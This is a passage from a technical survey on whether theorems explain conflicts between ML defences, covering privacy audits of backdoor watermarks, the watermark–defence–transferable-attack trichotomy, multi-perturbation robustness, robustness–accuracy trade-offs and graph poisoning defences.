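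They also prove a stronger result for many guesses: with $\delta=0$, the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given threshold than if each guess were independently correct with the maximum probability. Their proof conditions on the model and uses Bayes' rule to bound the probability of each secret in turn. The same steps work for $m$ labels under replacement. At $\epsilon=1$, a model therefore has a probability below $10^{-18}$ of matching 67 or more of 100 independent triggers, so a lucky training run is not a realistic way to exceed the ceiling.

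In experiments on CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues used 5,000 canaries and let the auditor see every training step and insert artificial gradients. For models with a calculated $\epsilon$ of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. In a weaker type of audit, some of the canaries were ordinary images with wrong labels, much like watermark triggers.

A watermark with random labels can thus be used to audit the training that embeds it. The next table gives the smallest $\epsilon$ consistent with the average watermark accuracies that Szyller and Asokan measured. The last two columns are for their fix, in which a separate optimiser trained the triggers without clipping or noise. The figures assume independent uniform labels and do not account for sampling error.

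| Dataset | DP-SGD on all images: replacement | DP-SGD on all images: adding or removing | Separate optimiser: replacement | Separate optimiser: adding or removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.6 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 1.3 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The repair removed the triggers from the privacy guarantee. The FashionMNIST result confirms this, since a watermark accuracy of 99% is incompatible with $\epsilon=3$ under either definition. On MNIST, the excess under the second definition is small. The CIFAR-10 result does not prove a violation, but the triggers there were trained in the same way and had no more protection.

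### Other published bounds

Formulas of this kind are older than the audit. *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) limits how confidently an attacker can infer a sensitive attribute. If the attacker initially gives the true value a probability of $w$, then with $\delta=0$ and possible values at most one unit apart, the probability after seeing the output is at most

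$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\epsilon}\,\frac{1-w}{w}}.$$

With $w=1/m$, this is again the replacement ceiling.

*Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022) uses a definition that protects only the labels, and proves its bound by replacing one label, as in the derivation above. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) extends the approach to $f$-DP, which describes privacy with a curve of error rates instead of one pair of numbers. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a 2024 audit in which the auditor guesses which of $K$ canaries the trainer used, which is closer to guessing one of $m$ labels. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports that the bound by Steinke and colleagues is not tight for Gaussian noise, which is consistent with the gap between 95.5% and 26%.

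### Where the proof stops

The ceiling applies only to triggers that the privacy guarantee covers, so it sets no limit for triggers trained outside DP-SGD.

The ceiling also rises quickly when several records carry the same trigger and label. Changing the label then means changing all $k$ records, so the privacy inequality applies $k$ times. With $\delta=0$, the replacement ceiling becomes

$$a\le\frac{e^{k\epsilon}}{e^{k\epsilon}+m-1}.$$

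At $\epsilon=1$ with ten classes, the ceiling rises from 23% for one record to 45% for two, 69% for three and 94% for five. A positive $\delta$ raises it further. An owner could therefore avoid the proven conflict at $\epsilon=1$ by including each trigger a few times, if the training method can use the copies. A patch watermark on 10% of FashionMNIST's 60,000 training images gives 6,000 records the same pattern and label, so the ceiling is practically 100%.

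Finally, the labels must be random. If half of the triggers have the same label and the model's trainer can tell nothing else about them, the formula with $w=\tfrac12$ allows 73% accuracy at $\epsilon=1$ instead of 23%. If the labels are what an unmarked model would answer anyway, accuracy can be 100% with perfect privacy, but the watermark then proves nothing. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* deals with this by measuring only the attacker's advantage over guesses that don't depend on the protected labels. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026), which concerns audits without a randomised training run, the two-class ceiling becomes $1/(1+e^{-\gamma-\epsilon})$, and a positive $\gamma$ raises it as a larger $\epsilon$ would.

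## Whether existing theorems reach the conflicts seen in experiments

The ceiling on private watermarks covers only one pair of defences. For some other pairs, published theorems appear to prove the conflicts found in experiments. A theorem explains a measured conflict only if it covers the same guarantees and the kind of data used in the experiment.

### Watermarks, adversarial defences and transferable attacks

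When Szyller and Asokan combined a backdoor watermark with adversarial training, robust accuracy fell well past their threshold on two of three datasets. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) contains the closest theorem. It states that for every learning task, at least one of the following exists: a watermark, a defence or a transferable attack. A transferable attack consists of test inputs that look ordinary but fool every model that anyone could train with a given amount of computing power.

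A learning task here is a probability distribution over pairs. Each pair consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule that determines which of two labels is correct for each input. Two players, a verifier called Alice and a prover called Bob, can draw labelled examples but don't know the rule. A player's computing power is the number of logic gates in their circuit. Let $\beta$ be the error rate a good model may have.

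| | What the players do | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Alice trains a model with error at most $\beta$ and sends it to Bob with some test inputs, which he has to label | Any Bob below a stated computing limit gets more than $2\beta$ of them wrong and can't tell them from ordinary inputs; someone with Alice's computing power could get at most $2\beta$ wrong |
| Adversarial defence | Bob trains a model with error at most $\beta$ and sends it to Alice, who replies with test inputs | For any Alice below a stated limit, Bob raises an alarm or his model gets at most $7\beta$ wrong; he rarely raises an alarm on ordinary inputs |
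| Transferable attack | Alice sends only test inputs, and Bob labels them | Any Bob below a stated limit gets more than $2\beta$ wrong and can't tell them from ordinary inputs |

In this watermark test, the owner recognises a copy by its mistakes on inputs that an independently trained model would get right. The experiments use the more usual test, in which the owner checks that the copy gives the chosen trigger labels.

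The proof turns the watermark test into a game. Alice chooses a circuit that produces a model and test inputs, and Bob chooses one that labels inputs and can raise an alarm. A fair coin decides whether Bob receives Alice's inputs or ordinary ones. He wins on Alice's inputs if he labels them well or raises the alarm, and on ordinary inputs if he labels them well without raising it. He also wins if Alice's model has an error above $\beta$. A classical theorem about such games shows that each player has a best randomised strategy, and these strategies determine Bob's chance of winning.

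1. If that chance is at least $\tfrac{19}{24}$, Bob can build a defence. He trains his own model, runs his winning strategy on any inputs he receives, and raises the alarm if the strategy does or if its labels differ from his model's on more than $3\beta$ of the inputs. When there is no alarm and the strategy's labels are at most $2\beta$ wrong, his model is at most $5\beta$ wrong, which is within the limit of $7\beta$.
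2. If the chance is lower, Alice's inputs resist every sufficiently small Bob. When someone with more computing power could label them correctly, she has a watermark.
3. When nobody with that greater power could, her inputs are a transferable attack.

An optimal strategy may be a random mixture of a great many circuits. Głuch and colleagues use an earlier result that a much smaller mixture does almost as well. A single circuit containing that smaller mixture has roughly the square of the original size. They conclude, as a rule of thumb, that if a defence exists under the theorem's assumptions, about $T^2$ gates are enough to resist an attacker with $T$ gates. For example, about a trillion gates would be enough against an attacker with a million.

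The formal theorem is weaker than the summary suggests. A defence need only accept ordinary inputs with probability $\tfrac{13}{24}$ and may miss a successful attack with probability $\tfrac{11}{24}$, so it can be only about eight percentage points better than an alarm that goes off at random. A transferable attack need only cause the extra errors one time in eight, and Bob's response to its inputs may differ from his response to ordinary ones by up to 40 percentage points. An attacker who sent obviously odd inputs one time in eight, and ordinary ones otherwise, would still count as undetectable. The theorem also shows only that one of the three outcomes exists for at least a third of input lengths.

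### Tasks that have each of the three

Głuch and colleagues construct a defence that can resist attackers with unlimited computing power on tasks with a bounded VC-dimension. The VC-dimension is the largest number of inputs that the possible rules can label in every combination, and a low value means that the rules can be learned from few examples. The defender's circuit size grows polynomially with the VC-dimension and $1/\beta$.

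For every $d$, they also construct a task of VC-dimension $d$ that has a watermark. The owner needs a number of gates proportional to $d/\beta$, and the watermark resists any Bob with at most $d/100$ gates.

The example of a transferable attack uses points on a circle, which a hidden line through the centre divides into two classes. Half of the points are encrypted, together with their labels, by a method that lets anyone compute on the data without decrypting it.

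1. From about 100 examples, Alice estimates the line closely enough to have an error of 1%.
2. She picks a point very near her estimated line, encrypts it and sends it to Bob. The encryption prevents him from noticing that the point is near the line.
3. Bob may use on the order of 10,000 examples, but his error is still about 0.1%. His mistakes all lie near the line, so he gets about 10% of Alice's encrypted points wrong.
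4. Alice sends encrypted points only half the time, as often as they occur in ordinary data. Bob's overall error is then about 5%, which exceeds $2\beta$.

An encrypted label can take many valid forms, so this task falls outside the two-label setting of the main theorem. Głuch and colleagues also prove that every task with a transferable attack contains a cryptographic ingredient, a pair of clearly different distributions that no circuit below a stated size can tell apart. Transferable attacks therefore can't exist on computationally simple tasks.

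### When a watermark and a defence can coexist

The theorem guarantees that at least one of the three exists, but it does not rule out two or more. Głuch and colleagues note that their watermarked tasks of bounded VC-dimension also have a defence.

Suppose that Bob's defence needs less computing power than the watermark is meant to resist, and that Alice can make her watermark with less computing power than the defence is meant to resist. Bob receives Alice's watermarked model, ignores it, trains his own defended model, and uses that to label her test inputs. Nobody with his computing power can tell these inputs from ordinary ones, so his defence usually raises no alarm. The definition of a defence then implies that he gets at most a fraction $7\beta$ of them wrong, while the definition of a watermark implies that he gets more than $2\beta$ wrong. Both can hold only if his error is above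 $2\beta$ and no more than $7\beta$. If the definitions used the same limit, a watermark and a defence could not coexist at these levels of computing power.

This argument doesn't apply to a defender with more computing power than the watermark is designed to resist. In the published example, the watermark resists only circuits with $d/100$ gates, which are too small to read the number of examples needed to learn the task. The defence uses far more gates, so the watermark isn't designed to resist it.

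This theorem doesn't explain the fall in robust accuracy that Szyller and Asokan measured, because it concerns different guarantees. Szyller and Asokan took their trigger images from another dataset, so a thief could easily have distinguished the triggers from ordinary inputs. Głuch and colleagues list the scheme by Adi and colleagues as removable in their comparison of watermarking schemes. The defence that Głuch and colleagues consider also detects arbitrary harmful inputs and may refuse to answer, whereas adversarial training never refuses and covers only small alterations. The theorem describes how circuit sizes grow with the length of the input, so little can be concluded from it about one dataset of fixed size.

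Głuch and colleagues suggest that when a procedure with a budget of $T^2$ fails to produce a defence, this is evidence of a transferable attack, and that such an attack would rule out a watermark in their framework. But under the theorem, a watermark could also explain the lack of a defence. One failed procedure is also weak evidence that no defence exists, for the same reasons that a failed tuning search is.

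### Robustness to several kinds of alteration

A true impossibility theorem comes from Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They asked whether a model that resists one kind of alteration can also resist another, and proved that on one constructed distribution it can't. They took the distribution from Tsipras and colleagues (2019), who had used it in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

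$$x_0=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p_0,\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p_0,\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,1).$$

The shift $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. Suppose $p_0$ is 95%, $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. Then the feature $x_0$ gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other features is almost useless alone because its noise is far larger than 0.03, but the sign of their sum is right 99.87% of the time.

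One attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.06. A second may change any features by a total of at most 2. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier has an error rate of at least 50% when averaged over the two attacks, so none does better than a classifier that gives every input the same label.

1. The attacker with the limit on each feature leaves $x_0$ alone and shifts all the others by $2\eta$ towards the wrong label.
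2. The attacker with the limit on the total reverses the sign of $x_0$, which uses up the whole allowance of 2.
3. Shifting the weak features of a $+1$ example gives an $x_0$ that is $+1$ with probability $p_0$ and other features centred on $-\eta$. Reversing $x_0$ in a $-1$ example gives exactly the same distribution.
4. The classifier can't tell these two cases apart, but they require opposite answers. Its error rates in the two cases therefore add up to 100%. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the average is 50%, and cleverer attacks could only raise it.

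This is a fundamental incompatibility in the strict sense, and it holds even with unlimited data and computation. But it depends heavily on the sizes of the alterations. If the total change must stay below 1, the attacker can't change the sign of $x_0$, and a classifier that looks only at $x_0$ is right 95% of the time under both attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for small changes to every feature combined with rotations and shifts of an image. They also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against pairs of attacks and tested them on 1,000 images. In the table, the combined model, which is trained against both attacks, counts as correct on an image only if it withstands both. The last column gives the lower of the accuracies of two models trained separately, one against each attack. This is the best the combined model could do if there were no trade-off.

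| Dataset | Alterations | Combined model | Without a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Limit per pixel; rotation and shift | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Limit per pixel; limit on the total | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Limit per pixel; rotation and shift | 65.7% | 71.0% |

All three cases show a trade-off of five to eight points, whereas on the constructed distribution no classifier beats guessing. Under a 10-point allowance, none of these losses would count as a conflict. Tramèr and Boneh warn that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that vulnerability is inevitable in practice. They suggest a looser connection, in which networks may learn superficial patterns in images that behave like the weak features.

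At least part of the loss comes from the training methods. The worst result was about 50% accuracy, on MNIST with three kinds of alteration. Most MNIST pixels are zero, and the networks had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. The gradient is zero in that range, so the gradient-based attacks used in training failed, while attacks that don't need gradients succeeded. Training with a better attack might therefore recover some of the accuracy.

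On CIFAR-10, rotated images have black pixels at the edges. Tramèr and Boneh note that a simple rule could send images with black edges to the model trained on rotations and all others to the model trained on small pixel changes. By their reasoning, this gives the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, about 77%. The jointly trained network reached only 73%, so adversarial training missed a better solution that existed.

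Robustness to each attack separately may also be too weak a guarantee. When the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues built the distribution to show a conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Where this conflict exists, making a model robust would use up some of the permitted loss of utility before anyone added a second defence.

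On this distribution, a classifier can be more accurate than $x_0$ only if it trusts the weak features when they contradict $x_0$. An attacker who shifts the weak features can create that contradiction in 95% of examples, and the classifier then trusts the wrong side. If its ordinary error is $\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\delta.$$

With $p_0$ at 95%, the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore classify at most 19% of altered examples correctly, while one with 95% ordinary accuracy may keep all of its accuracy under attack.

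Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images are different. If two classes overlap or nearly touch, a small change can turn an example of one into a plausible example of the other. Yang and colleagues therefore measured how far apart the classes are, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

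| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual alteration limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the alteration limit, and Yang and colleagues prove that this is enough for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. Suppose all possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An image altered by less than $r$ is within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier classifies it correctly. They conclude that the trade-off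 is not inherent and comes from current training methods.

The theorem is correct, but the measurements support the conclusion less than they seem to. The proof needs the distance between all images that could occur, but the table covers only a finite sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion holds for new images only if the data represent the full classes.

The constructed distribution shows why that assumption matters. Suppose someone drew 60,000 examples from it, again with 10,000 weak features and a shift of 0.03. With so much independent noise, any two examples almost certainly differ widely in at least one feature. The chance that even one pair with different labels is closer than 4 is less than one in a billion. The alteration limit is 0.06, so the classes need to be only 0.12 apart. This sample would pass the test by a wider margin than any of the four image datasets,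 yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new examples from this distribution. Separation in a finite sample therefore can't rule out the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved.

Yang and colleagues also object that the proved trade-off needs alterations at least as large as the distance between the class averages, and that the usual limits on alterations are much smaller than the separation between real images of different classes. But the class averages can be much closer together than the data points are. In the example, the averages are 0.06 apart in each weak feature, while the nearest data points of different classes are more than 4 apart.

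People usually recognise photographs despite such tiny changes, which is better evidence that a robust classifier exists for them. But a training method may not be able to find that classifier. A test photograph of a cat may be just as far from every cat in the training data as from every dog, so the distances between training images aren't enough to label it correctly.

Yang and colleagues' experiments show this difficulty. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.81% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0% on altered ones. Adversarial training gave 83.51% and 43.51%. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of its training images when they were unaltered and about 93% when they were altered. It could evidently meet both requirements on its training images, but its robustness carried over poorly to new ones.

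Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped somewhat. With dropout, TRADES, the best method Yang and colleagues tested, reached 84.69% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 52.32% on altered ones. On SVHN, dropout raised the accuracy of a version of TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% on unaltered images and from 54.37% to 62.41% on altered ones. Large gaps remained, and they call the discrepancy between theory and practice poorly understood.

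Two possible explanations come from earlier work that they cite. In some constructed problems, learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one, and in others it takes far more computation. If the same is true of photographs, it might be impossible to learn a classifier that is both accurate and robust with any realistic amount of data or computing power, even though one exists. Measuring the separation between classes can't rule out either explanation.

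Neither side of the dispute has proved its case. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) still describes both the claim that the trade-off is inevitable and the argument from separation against it. In their 2025 paper, Głuch and colleagues report that researchers know of provable defences against general attacks only for restricted classes of functions. Their defence for tasks of bounded VC-dimension keeps ordinary error low, but it may reject inputs instead of labelling them, so it doesn't settle whether a classifier that must label every input can be both accurate and robust on photographs.

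### The claimed contradiction for graph data

Sazonov, Lukyanov and Meleshin (2024), in *The Defender's Dilemma*, claim to prove a contradiction between two defences for models that classify the nodes of a graph. Such a model might predict a scientific paper's topic from its text and citation links. An attacker can add false links before training (a form of poisoning) or alter links once the model is in use. One defence deletes suspicious links before training. The other is adversarial training, which here means training on graphs with altered links.

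Their theorem makes several assumptions. The attacker on the finished model may add or delete links up to a fixed share $b$ of all $E$ links, and adversarial training uses the same attack with the same share. The poisoning defence only deletes links, and it removes a share $m$ of them. Under these assumptions, they prove two statements:

- The more links the poisoning defence deletes, the fewer altered graphs adversarial training can generate.
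- The more links it deletes, the weaker the correlation between the number of links changed in training and the number changed by the real attacker.

The first statement follows from how they define the attack budget. A graph with $V$ nodes has $M=V(V-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, and each change adds or deletes one link. Their formula for the number of graphs within $k$ changes simplifies to

$$\sum_{k_1=0}^{k}\binom{E}{k_1}\sum_{k_2=0}^{k-k_1}\binom{M-E}{k_2}=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{M}{j}.$$

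The right-hand side no longer contains the number of links $E$, so deleting links changes the result only by lowering the budget $k$. On Cora, a citation dataset counted as having 10,556 links, a 5% budget allows 527 changes. If the poisoning defence deletes 20% of the links, 5% of the remainder allows only 422. Raising the training budget to 6.25% restores the original 527 changes, and therefore exactly the same number of altered graphs.

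The second statement relies on a questionable model of the attack. Sazonov and colleagues treat each change as a random choice and assume that adversarial training repeats the real attacker's choices until its smaller budget runs out. The correlation is then $\sqrt{1-m}$, which is still 0.89 when the defence deletes 20% of the links. If the attacker and the trainer made their random choices independently, the correlation would be zero even without a poisoning defence. Real attackers also choose links for their effect on the model, so the number of changes is weak evidence of whether training prepared the model for them.

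Neither statement mentions accuracy or the success rate of an attack, so the theorem sets no minimum loss for the combination. Sazonov and colleagues infer only that adversarial training may protect against the wrong alterations. That is a plausible reason for a conflict, much like the conjectures that Szyller and Asokan tested, but it doesn't prove that the two guarantees exclude each other.

The experiments used two small graph networks on Cora and on a graph of products that customers bought together. Without attacks, combining the defences did no particular harm and sometimes improved accuracy. Under a single attack, the combination did markedly worse than the defence designed for that attack. One of the defences limits gradients and generates no altered graphs, so the theorem can't explain its results. All attacks and defences used settings chosen on Cora, even on the other dataset,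 so a conflict of configurations is hard to rule out.

Sazonov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only attacks on a graph's links and only poisoning defences that delete data, and that their results don't show that joint protection is impossible. As a remedy, they propose allowing larger alterations during adversarial training, for instance 10% of the graph when the expected attacker can change 5%.
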